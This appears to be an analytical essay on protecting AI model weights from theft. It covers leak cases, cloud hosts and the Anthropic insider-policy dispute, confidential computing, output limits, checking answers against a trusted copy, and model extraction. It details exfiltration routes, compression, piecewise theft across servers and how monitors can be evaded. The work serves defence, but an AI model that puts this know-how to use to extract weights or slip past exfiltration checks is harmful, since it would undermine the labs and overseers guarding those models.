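| Moves them to two offline stores | 0.2% | 18.4% |
| Moves them to one neglected server | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Deletes every copy | 0% | 18.2% |

Moving the old models offline makes them about ninety times safer and adds almost nothing to the lab's total risk. Keeping them on the neglected server also makes them safer than they were in service, but it raises the chance of losing at least one model by about four percentage points. Retiring the other models does not make the newest one any safer. These results assume that the lab removes every copy of the old weights from the data centres. Any copy it misses is still exposed there.

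Offline storage is safer because it removes most routes of attack. The weights aren't loaded into any chip's memory, customers can't query them, and attackers can't reach them over the internet. The main remaining risks are theft by someone with physical access and an attack while staff copy files in or out. Isolation still fails sometimes. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 sets of malware that used USB devices to get into isolated networks over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. One expert told RAND that classified networks that test their own isolation recorded unintended communications about 300 times a year. Offline storage that goes unopened for years should fail less often than a network in daily use.

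The risk of theft grows the longer a lab preserves a model's weights. Two offline stores, each with a 0.1% annual chance of theft, have a 5.8% chance of at least one theft over thirty years. That is still much less than the 18.2% from one more year of service in twenty data centres, but it keeps rising if the promise to preserve the weights has no end date. A lab that wants to be able to bring a model back also needs a second copy of the weights in case of fire, and a second copy of the encryption keys in case it loses the first. Each extra copy protects against accidental loss but gives a thief another target. Anthropic did not specify in its commitment how many copies it would keep or whether they would be offline.

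The EU's rules may stop applying to an old model long before the lab stops storing it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, so more of a lab's archive will become exempt as freely available models improve. This is presumably because nobody needs to steal a model when they can download a better one for free, but an old model's value to a thief also depends on what else they could learn from it.

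### The leaks on record

Few weight leaks are known, and the two that RAND had in mind in 2024 both started with a copy the developer had given to someone else.

The first was Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download them. The approved recipients already had the files, so no one had to break into Meta.

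The risk of a LLaMA leak depended mainly on the number of recipients. If a thousand people receive the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of passing them on, the chance of a leak is 63.2%, the same as for a thousand employees. The real chance per person was probably higher, since outside researchers have less to lose than employees and Meta couldn't monitor their computers. The number of models made little difference, because a recipient who could leak one of LLaMA's four sizes could leak them all.

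In the second case, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. The version had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leaked file to a customer. This may discourage future leaks, though it doesn't help the company recover a file that has already leaked.

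Miqu fits several of the kinds of copy described above. It was a compressed copy of an old model, and a customer still had the file after Mistral had moved on to newer models. Having fewer models would have helped only if Mistral had never made this one or had never let it leave the company. Giving the file to fewer recipients, or giving them API access instead, would have closed off this route.

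In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it didn't distribute the weights of its unreleased models to anyone outside the company except its partner Microsoft. Other outsiders got access through an API. Under this policy, a customer's employees have no weights file to leak, but a second company, with its own staff and systems, also holds the weights.

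The third case is more like a break-in. NovelAI sells a subscription service that generates stories and images. In October 2022 it announced that an intruder had got into its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and into other repositories. Its image models and source code soon circulated online. NovelAI had built those models on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the thief gained only the company's additional training. The weights leaked from the company's own systems, and neither outside recipients nor the number of models seems to have played a part. The more likely weakness is where the company kept its copies. Code repositories are designed for easy sharing, so they are a poor place to keep weights or the passwords that lead to them.

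The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented theft, but that finding probably concerns only the most capable models. Otherwise, it would be hard to reconcile with the NovelAI case.

Anthropic had several leaks in 2026, but no loss of weights was reported in them. In March, a default setting in the company's content management system made uploaded files public and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. The same month, a packaging error released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to a summary in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The "theft" in that title refers to distillation. Similar mistakes could expose a stray copy of some weights, although a file of several hundred gigabytes is much less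 likely than source code to be included in a software package unnoticed.

The April incident is more relevant to the question of numbers. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to 40 large technology firms because it feared that hackers would misuse it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum got in through a computer system meant for the company's outside vendors. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group reportedly guessed where the model was. The reports describe people using the model, a much smaller loss than a copy of its weights. But anyone who had judged the exposure by the 40 approved firms would have missed the vendor system.

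All three leaks of weights became known because someone posted the files in public. A spy agency that copied a lab's weights would have every reason to keep the theft secret. RAND notes that most attacks by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The record must therefore underrepresent thefts by people who wanted to keep a model for themselves, so these cases don't show that outside recipients are the main danger and intruders a minor one.

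The absence of confirmed thefts from leading labs is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose ten such labs went three years, or 30 lab-years in total, without a publicly confirmed theft. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3 in 30, or one theft per lab every ten years. If only one theft in ten becomes public, the same record is compatible with up to about one theft per lab every year.

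The three leaks show that a lab can lose its weights by giving them to outsiders. They are much weaker evidence on whether a lab with many models is at greater risk than a lab with few. The number of models doesn't appear to have made the difference in any of the three, but three cases can't rule out an effect. To measure one, researchers would have to compare labs with few models to labs with many, using a reliable count of the thefts at each, including those nobody has noticed.

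## Hosting by cloud companies and customers

A lab that rents its computers from a cloud company has also given its weights to an outsider. The cloud company presumably guards them much better than the customer whose employee leaked Miqu, but in both cases the lab can't choose the staff or see everything that happens on the machines.

### What a new host brings

A lab that adds a host takes on risks from that host's whole organisation. The host's administrators run the machines, its technicians replace broken parts, and its guards decide who enters the building. The host buys hardware and software from its own suppliers, and an attacker could tamper with either before it arrives. It must also obey the courts and governments of the countries where it operates.

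According to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted service from the AI company, the provider of the machines can read anything in their memory unless confidential computing prevents it.

The lab may also be unable to monitor its own weights. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to many labs' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns one deployment account per model provider in each region (a cluster of data centres in one area) and copies the provider's software into it. The provider can't access that account or Bedrock's logs. This stops labs from reading customers' prompts, but it also means they have to rely on AWS to search the logs for signs of a thief.

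AWS creates accounts per provider, not per model, so a second model from the same lab would go into the same accounts. The software that protects the weights could also stay the same. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, recommends a loading program that works with many models and rarely needs to change.

The table compares two of the changes that the invented lab considered earlier.

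| What the lab takes on | A fourth cloud company | A seventh model on the three existing hosts |
|---|---|---|
| People who could reach the machines | Another company's administrators, technicians and guards | Few or none |
| Buildings | Five data centres | None, unless demand grows |
| Suppliers | The new company's | None, unless the model needs a different chip |
| Legal jurisdictions | Any country where only the new company operates | None |
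| Systems for logins, keys and logs | A separate set | None |
| Stored copies | 60 | 40 |

The two changes are similar only in the number of stored copies. A seventh model adds some risk, since engineers have to install and update it and may make a mistake each time. But they would be working on systems they already know.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would host its Claude models, as Amazon and Google already did, and people argued publicly about how much risk a host adds. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), that a lab's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

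The "RSP" is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on safety and security. Version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) was in force at the time. It included a security standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for more capable models. Under that standard, Anthropic would be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal weights, including criminal groups, terrorists and "corporate espionage teams".

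Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of its hosts.
2. Claude is available in many regions of the three companies' clouds, so its weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at a host ordered a theft, the host's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could get the weights out.

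He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaching its policy. He objected that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had promised, but he did not call its choice of hosts reckless. In a postscript he described as much less certain, he suggested that outside attackers might also get in, because Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely, and the argument doesn't require one to be likely. He guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was also a serious crime with a modest payoff. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied on Twitter that executives would go to prison and that Microsoft would lose far more by getting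 caught than it could gain. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero.

Nobody can check these guesses, but this kind of risk clearly grows with the number of hosts. If the 6% came from three independent and equally tempted companies, adding a fourth would raise the risk to 7.9%. Adding a seventh model to the same three hosts would change the risk only if that model were more tempting than the others.

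### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He added that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that a policy change on May 14, 2025 addressed the concern.

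That change, made to a footnote, put all "sophisticated" insiders and all insiders working for a state outside the scope of ASL-3, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

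Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, defended the exclusion, saying that the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. For models at this level, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough.

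Clinton's and Karnofsky's replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere and those protections might still not guard against a host's executives. In that case, though, Clinton's assurance of "ASL-3 everywhere" wouldn't answer Habryka's question, which was about those executives.

### Who counts as an insider

The exclusion helps Anthropic only if a host's staff count as "insiders". Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, and they took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that there would be 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders on that reading, but 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's, because many people at the hosts can reach the machines. He also posted an answer from Google's Gemini model, which quoted a passage in the policy requiring Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. That requirement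 suggests the policy treated partners as separate from insiders.

Karnofsky rejected the larger number. He didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected most of the people who met the definition to work at Anthropic. He also pointed to a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported his broader use of the word.

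Habryka answered that thieves don't need authorisation. The policy referred to access to systems that process the weights, and a data centre's executives have that access even if they aren't authorised to see the weights. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and said that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

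His clarification reduced the number of insiders but brought back the original problem. If only people with authorised access count as insiders, the exclusion doesn't cover an executive without it, so Anthropic has promised to withstand that executive's espionage team. Karnofsky guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but said he wasn't confident of this.

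The number of people near the machines means little without an estimate of what each of them could do there. If everyone posed the earlier risk of 0.1% per year, the lower count of 50 to 100 people would give a 4.9% to 9.5% annual chance of a theft, and the higher count of 2,000 to 3,000 would give 86.5% to 95.0%. But a technician who can touch a server is surely less dangerous than an engineer who is allowed to copy the weights. If each of 2,500 people had a 0.003% chance, their combined risk would be 7.2%, the same as for 75 people at 0.1%.

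Criminals often get in by hacking an insider's account, which another commenter said is a problem whichever reading is right. If the exclusion covers a large share of the technical staff, it's hard to see how Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime without also protecting the weights from those staff. A new host makes this worse by adding accounts for criminals to take over.

### What changed in 2026

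The dispute ended with Karnofsky unconvinced and Habryka 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading. Neither side published details of how the hosts protected Claude. Habryka suggested three fixes, in order of preference: adding an explicit exception for major cloud companies, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the policy's next version. He also said the policy was probably too detailed, because it's hard to know in advance which measures will matter most.

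Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as RAND's SL5, on its own. Anthropic now sets out its security plans in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which it describes as "nonbinding". It also publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances.

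The announcement did not address whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders. The change makes another dispute of this kind less likely, because a company that misses a nonbinding goal hasn't broken a promise. The change does not affect who can reach the machines. Outsiders may learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the security of model weights.

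### How confidential computing works

A lab that doesn't fully trust a host can try to make the weights unreadable to it. Encrypting the stored file is not enough, because a chip needs the actual numbers to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say they aren't yet practical for models of this size. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere on the host's machines, and confidential computing aims to restrict that to a small area the host's staff can't look into. It works in four steps:

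1. The lab encrypts the weights before sending them to the host and stores the key separately.
2. The host starts a small program in a sealed-off part of a machine, called an enclave. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the program and the software beneath it, then signs the result. This signed proof of the machine's state is called an attestation.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the lab approved. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this enclave can read.
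4. The enclave decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read. It accepts users' requests and returns the model's answers, but never releases the weights.

The fingerprint stops the host from substituting its own program. If an administrator added a line of code that saved the weights to disk, the fingerprint would change and the key server would not send the key. The lab still has to make sure the approved program doesn't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party inspect the program's source code and build it independently, to confirm that the running version matches that code.

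AI chips complicate this, because the enclave is often on a machine's main processor while the model runs on a separate chip. Some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode. For chips without one, engineers can attach the chip to the enclave, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is "not airtight".

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the design guide, describes a system of this kind that the company was building. A small trusted program handles the decrypted weights and runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. Anthropic said that the features needed to share encrypted memory with AI chips weren't well established, and that in the meantime it would rely on its hosts for the physical security of data centres and for the software that separates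 customers on a shared machine.

This is probably the best public evidence on Habryka's question. A few months before the dispute, Anthropic's plan depended on the hosts to keep out people with physical access, so it wasn't relying on encryption alone to stop a host from stealing the weights. That doesn't prove that a host could have stolen them, since the hosts have their own defences. The company has remained interested in confidential computing. In the summary of a conference talk in June, Clinton (2026) called it "the control that protects the control", meaning that it protects the weights of models that defenders will use to find security bugs.

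### Amazon's controls

One commenter in the dispute argued that Habryka had confused standing next to a machine with having access to it. The commenter's example was Nitro, the hardware and software on which AWS runs its servers. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, however senior they are. Staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of logged and audited commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

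Amazon extended this approach to AI models in December 2025 with Mantle, a new system for running models on Bedrock. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* reports that Mantle has no tools for remote login and runs only software that AWS has signed. The parts that handle weights also produce attestations. LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, a guide for programmers, lists Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most sensitive models, as available there.

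Most of the evidence for these controls comes from Amazon. The commenter cited a review by the security company NCC Group, which found no gaps in Nitro that would undermine AWS's claims. But AWS hired NCC Group to review the system's architecture (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The review was published more than two years before Mantle, so it doesn't cover the newer system.

Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes stronger evidence for one component, the software that separates virtual machines. AWS engineers have proved mathematically that it keeps each virtual machine's data private during core operations such as starting and stopping. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, so they don't cover an attacker who tampers with it. The component is available on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, and the announcement doesn't mention AI chips.

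Habryka replied that there is a long history of successful attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware, and that ordinary data centres aren't yet built to withstand them. He and the commenter seem to have had different thieves in mind. Nitro's restrictions protect well against a dishonest administrator, or even a dishonest executive acting alone, but less well against the company itself, which designs the hardware, signs the software and controls the buildings. A theft by the company would be harder to hide because many people would have to cooperate, but that protection isn't a technical barrier.

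### The limits of confidential computing

The security of the weights depends heavily on who runs the key server. The host's own key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself. An attacker who took over the lab's administrator account with that host could also change the rules to grant themselves access. The lab can instead run its own key server, which is hard to build securely, or put the key service inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding a key service inside the enclave.

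Some weaknesses get worse as a lab adds deployments. An old version of the enclave program may have a known flaw, and the key server will keep accepting it until someone revokes its permission. A lab with more hosts has more of these permissions to track. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using the same key for too many copies, because its theft would compromise all of them. A thief may also keep stolen encrypted files in the hope of getting the key later.

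*CloakLM* reports that most models run without the technology because of the extra delay, which it puts at roughly 10% to 20%. The protection also fails unless every machine that shares the work supports it. Even in protected mode, current AI chips control access to the weights in their memory but don't encrypt them there.

Physical access remains the hardest problem. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used physical access to a server to defeat protections built into Intel or AMD processors. The chipmakers responded that their products don't promise to stop this kind of physical attack. TEE.fail also let the researchers forge attestations. This is more serious than a break-in at one machine, because a key server that accepted a forged attestation might send the key to a computer chosen by the attacker.

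Even with these limits, confidential computing can greatly reduce the risk that each host adds. Suppose each host independently has a 2% yearly chance of losing the weights. Suppose confidential computing lowers this to 0.2% but introduces a 0.5% chance of a flaw in the shared enclave program that exposes the weights everywhere.

| Number of hosts | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing |
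|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Three | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Four | 7.8% | 1.3% |

In this example, adding a fourth host raises the risk of weight theft by nearly two percentage points without the technology and by about 0.2 points with it. The numbers are invented, and the technology would help much less against a host willing to attack its own hardware.

### Customers' buildings and government sites

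Some customers want to run a model in their own buildings, usually because they can't let their data leave. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025 through Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install on their premises and disconnect from the internet. Amazon has a similar product for its general cloud services. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, customers can run Nitro-based hardware in their own facilities.

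A customer who hosts a model in their own server room controls physical access, the power supply and the staff, whereas a customer who uses it over the internet sees only its answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list customers' premises among the places where confidential computing could let a lab deploy a model without sharing it. But the main weakness of confidential computing matters most there, because the customer can examine the hardware for as long as they like without the lab or a cloud company noticing.

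At a disconnected site, the enclave can't contact a key server at the lab, so the keys have to be kept on site. If they are on an ordinary server that the customer runs, the customer can use them. The lab also can't withdraw a key remotely or quickly replace an enclave program that turns out to have a flaw. But disconnection protects these sites from internet attacks, as it does offline stores of retired models.

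There are also far more customers than cloud companies. A lab might have three cloud hosts but forty customers who want the model on their premises. If each of those customers had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of them would lose the weights is 33.1%. A second model on the same machines wouldn't change that figure, so a lab would reduce its risk more by limiting which customers can have a model on their premises than by limiting how many models it offers them.

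A government site can be safer than a commercial one. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Such a laboratory already has armed guards, vetted staff and isolated networks, so it may be closer to RAND's upper security levels than the company that trained the model. But it is also an obvious target for foreign intelligence agencies, which may already be trying to get in for other reasons. A government that hosts weights also has the expertise to study them, so the AI company has to trust the government's intentions as well as its security.

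### Data centres abroad

Labs also place weights in other countries, partly because some customers need their data to stay within national borders. AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* describes one such service, which sends requests only between two regions in India. The weights must be in India too, because the models run where the requests are sent. A lab offering the same guarantee in ten countries would need copies in all ten, even if it had only one model.

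If the invented lab opened two data centres in each of five more countries, it would have thirty instead of twenty. With an independent 1% chance of theft at each per year, its yearly risk would rise from 18.2% to 26.0%. This assumes that a foreign data centre is as risky as one at home, but it could be more or less risky. A large cloud company probably uses the same hardware and procedures everywhere, so a new region adds less technical risk than a new company would. The legal risk is more likely to differ, because local courts or security services may be able to seize equipment or order staff to cooperate.

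Unlike a contract, confidential computing helps protect the weights even if a government compels local staff to cooperate, because the staff don't have the key and the lab can keep the key server in its own country. The lab can also stop releasing keys to a region if relations deteriorate, although machines already running would still have the weights in memory. The protection is weakest against a government that seizes running machines and has specialists able to attack the hardware, but few governments have such specialists. A lab worried about those few can serve their countries from data centres elsewhere and accept the loss of customers whose data can't cross the border.

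## What live service adds: outgoing traffic and public queries

A lab can keep a stored copy of its weights on a machine with no outside connection, but a copy that serves customers has to be online. RAND points out that users expect constant access to these models, which limits how far a lab can isolate them. The serving machines must hold the weights in a usable form and send out answers all day. Confidential computing can hide the weights from a host's staff, but it doesn't remove this outgoing traffic. Live service also lets strangers query the model, and they may learn something about it from the answers without breaking in.

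The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal over a network. An attacker can send out a stolen password in a single message, but has to send out 1 TB of weights either quickly, which someone may notice, or slowly. A lab can therefore hinder a thief who is already inside its systems by limiting how much data leaves them, though this doesn't help against someone who carries the weights out on a drive.

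### The arithmetic of output limits

For the SL3 servers on which researchers can run their own code, RAND gives the example of an output limit of 400 KB per hour:

400 KB × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 3.5 GB a year

That is 0.35% of a 1 TB model, so copying the whole model would take about 285 years.

RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal a 1 TB model would need 83 years, but fifty accounts together could send out 600 GB a year and finish in twenty months. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or 10 GB for this model, and the fifty quotas add up to sixty times that. The lab therefore has to limit the total across all accounts, because an attacker might take over many of them, or the system that hands out the quotas.

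The same problem arises with sites. At SL4, the limit is enforced by hardware, such as cables that can carry only so much data, and it covers every connection between a protected setup and the outside world. RAND gives the example of 5% of the weights' size per year, though it says the right figure needs more research. But a lab may have several such setups. If each of the invented lab's twenty data centres had a 5% limit, together they could send out as much data in a year as the full set of weights contains. To keep the total at 5%, the lab would have to limit each data centre to 0.25%, and lower that limit whenever it opened another.

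### How much data a thief needs

A percentage limit also depends on how much data a thief needs to steal. RAND gives three reasons to assume that this is much less than the file on disk. A thief might take only 4 bits of each weight. Many models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which different parts of the model handle different inputs, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. People will probably also find other ways to reduce the amount needed. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the model's actual size, and preferably less.

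Newer evidence supports this caution. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times, although its main tests used models with only 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

The table shows how long RAND's two example limits would hold up a thief who used all of the permitted output.

| Data the thief needs from a 1 TB model | One server at 400 KB an hour | Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month |
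|---|---|---|
| The full file (1 TB) | 285 years | 20 months |
| A 4-bit version (250 GB) | 71 years | 5 months |
| A tenth of the file (100 GB) | 29 years | 2 months |

Even in the most pessimistic row, the server limit still works, but the account quotas fail. RAND adds that the whole approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The fifty accounts could send out a 10 GB model in six days.

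### Limits on a busy service

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would not do much harm to legitimate users. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm those users.

Part of the disagreement may be about which systems the limits apply to. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1 TB model whose service sends out 1,000 GB a day. A limit of 5% of the model's size per year would allow 137 MB a day, and the service sends out about 7,300 times that. At 2 KB per answer, the paper's assumed average, the limit would allow roughly 68,000 answers a day from a service that gives 500 million. A lab could probably accept such a limit on its research servers or on a model offered to a few customers, but not on a popular product.

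A lab can ease the conflict by making legitimate answers smaller. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the result to about 3% of the original size. A small model on the receiving side helps turn the compressed data back into text. If a lab did this for all its answers, the 1,000 GB a day would shrink to 30 GB, and a thief who used all of it would need 33 days instead of one to steal a 1 TB model. The method requires extra computing and loses some detail in the answers.

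The same paper tests a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the large model's servers. Of the problems that the small model had failed and a stronger model had solved, the small model then got 23% to 72% right on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But on most of the tests it did nearly as well, or better, when it answered its own questions. Much of the gain therefore came from reconsidering the problem rather than from the large model's ten bits, and the method is still far from replacing ordinary service.

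### Many copies of one model, or many models

Traffic makes the difference between copies and models especially important. An attacker who controls many running copies of one model can take a different piece from each. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. The theft could be over before anyone had time to react. Different models don't help a thief in this way, because someone with a sixth of each of six models can't combine the pieces into one that works.

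In this example, the invented lab sends out 1,000 GB of answers a day, and each of its models takes up 1 TB. The table gives the shortest time in which someone could steal model A through its own outgoing traffic, if stolen data filled all of that traffic.

| Situation | Model A's traffic per day | Shortest time to send out model A |
|---|---|---|
| Six models share the traffic equally | 167 GB | 6 days |
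| A seventh model brings its own new users | 167 GB | 6 days |
| A seventh model takes an equal share of existing users | 143 GB | 7 days |
| The lab retires the other five, and their users move to model A | 1,000 GB | 1 day |
| Model A's use then doubles | 2,000 GB | 12 hours |

By this measure, model A's weights become easier to get out as more people use model A. Adding another model therefore leaves model A as safe as before or slightly safer, while retiring the other models makes it less safe.

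This depends on how well the lab separates its models. The hypothetical lab keeps every variant at every data centre. If an attacker there could reach all the weights and all the outgoing connections, they could send out model A's weights alongside the other models' answers, and the shortest time to steal it would be one day however many models the lab had. Variants are another partial exception, because two lightly modified versions of one model have nearly the same weights, so an attacker might be able to combine pieces of each.

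Outgoing traffic can also grow without any new models or users. An answer in speech or video takes up far more data than the same answer in text, so a lab that adds a voice mode to an existing model creates more traffic in which a thief could hide stolen weights.

### Checking answers against a trusted copy

Since a popular service can't cut its traffic to a few gigabytes a year, the alternative is to make less of that traffic usable for theft. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider an attacker who fully controls the serving machines and tries to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Their defence has three steps:

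1. The lab logs every request and answer, along with the number that fixed the model's random choices.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the answers at random and reruns them on its own copy of the model.
3. The server flags any answer that differs from the rerun by more than an honest machine's would.

Even uncompromised machines don't always produce the same output, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. In the tests, this made more than one next token (a word or part of a word) possible only about 2% of the time. The smaller this leeway is, the less stolen data a thief can send out unnoticed. Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, so it is practical for the lab to check a sample of its traffic. The same checks also catch ordinary bugs.

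The researchers tested the method on four publicly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. For the largest, they calculated that less than 0.5% of the information in the answers could be stolen data that escaped the checks. In their example of a 1 TB model with 1,000 GB of traffic a day, an unnoticed theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

A slower theft gives the lab more chances to catch it by other means. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance, d, of detecting the attacker each day. The chance of completing a theft that lasts T days is then (1 − d)^T, the same formula as for many sites, but with days in place of sites. If d is 1%, the attacker has a 99% chance of completing a one-day theft and a 13% chance of completing a 200-day one. But if the attacker needs only a tenth of the file, as RAND advises labs to assume,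 the 200-day theft takes 20 days and the chance of completing it rises to 82%.

The estimate of 200 days also rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker has no physical access to the machines and can't leak data in other ways, such as through the timing of answers.
- Nobody can alter the logs.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- The checking server itself is secure.

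The last of these may be the hardest to meet, because an attacker who has taken over the serving machines may be able to take over the checking server too. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest running it on separate systems or keeping it almost entirely offline. They present the method as part of a larger defence, since it detects suspicious answers but doesn't by itself stop them from leaving. Their tests used 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations, and they leave open how much more leeway an attacker could gain by choosing prompts carefully. The tests also left out a common technique for speeding up answers.

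The checking server needs its own copy of every model it checks, so this defence adds to the number of copies. A seventh model at the invented lab would need at least one extra copy for checking. The extra copy is probably worthwhile, since it can be on a well-isolated machine, while the thousands of copies it helps to protect are online.

### What outsiders can extract by asking questions

The attacks discussed so far assume an attacker inside the lab's systems, but an outsider with an ordinary account can also try to work out a model's weights from its answers. Researchers call this model extraction, and it has recovered all the weights only of simple models. Brown and colleagues mention 2016 research that recovered every weight of a basic classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) through its public interface.

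The best-known result for large language models comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns the model's internal calculations into a probability for each possible next token. They also found the width of that layer in the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering the layer itself would cost less than $2,000. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

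The final layer is a small part of a large model and can't produce answers without the rest. The attack therefore came nowhere near stealing all the weights, but it showed that a public interface could reveal some of them exactly.

Each model that a lab serves is a separate target for this kind of attack, since an attacker who recovers Ada's final layer learns nothing about Babbage's. Both were small models from 2020, so a lab that keeps old models online gives outsiders more to query. But the attack relied on information that the interface returned, and one change to an interface can protect every model behind it. If a cloud company offers the same models through its own interface, that company has to make the change too, so a second interface may add more risk than a second model.

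RAND's security levels include some defences against extraction. At SL3, the lab limits how fast each account can send requests and looks for unusual patterns across all accounts. At SL4, it also makes small random changes to the answers. RAND considers these defences less reliable than most of its other measures because the field is new. Its experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible extraction attacks were or would become.

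### Distillation as a substitute for theft

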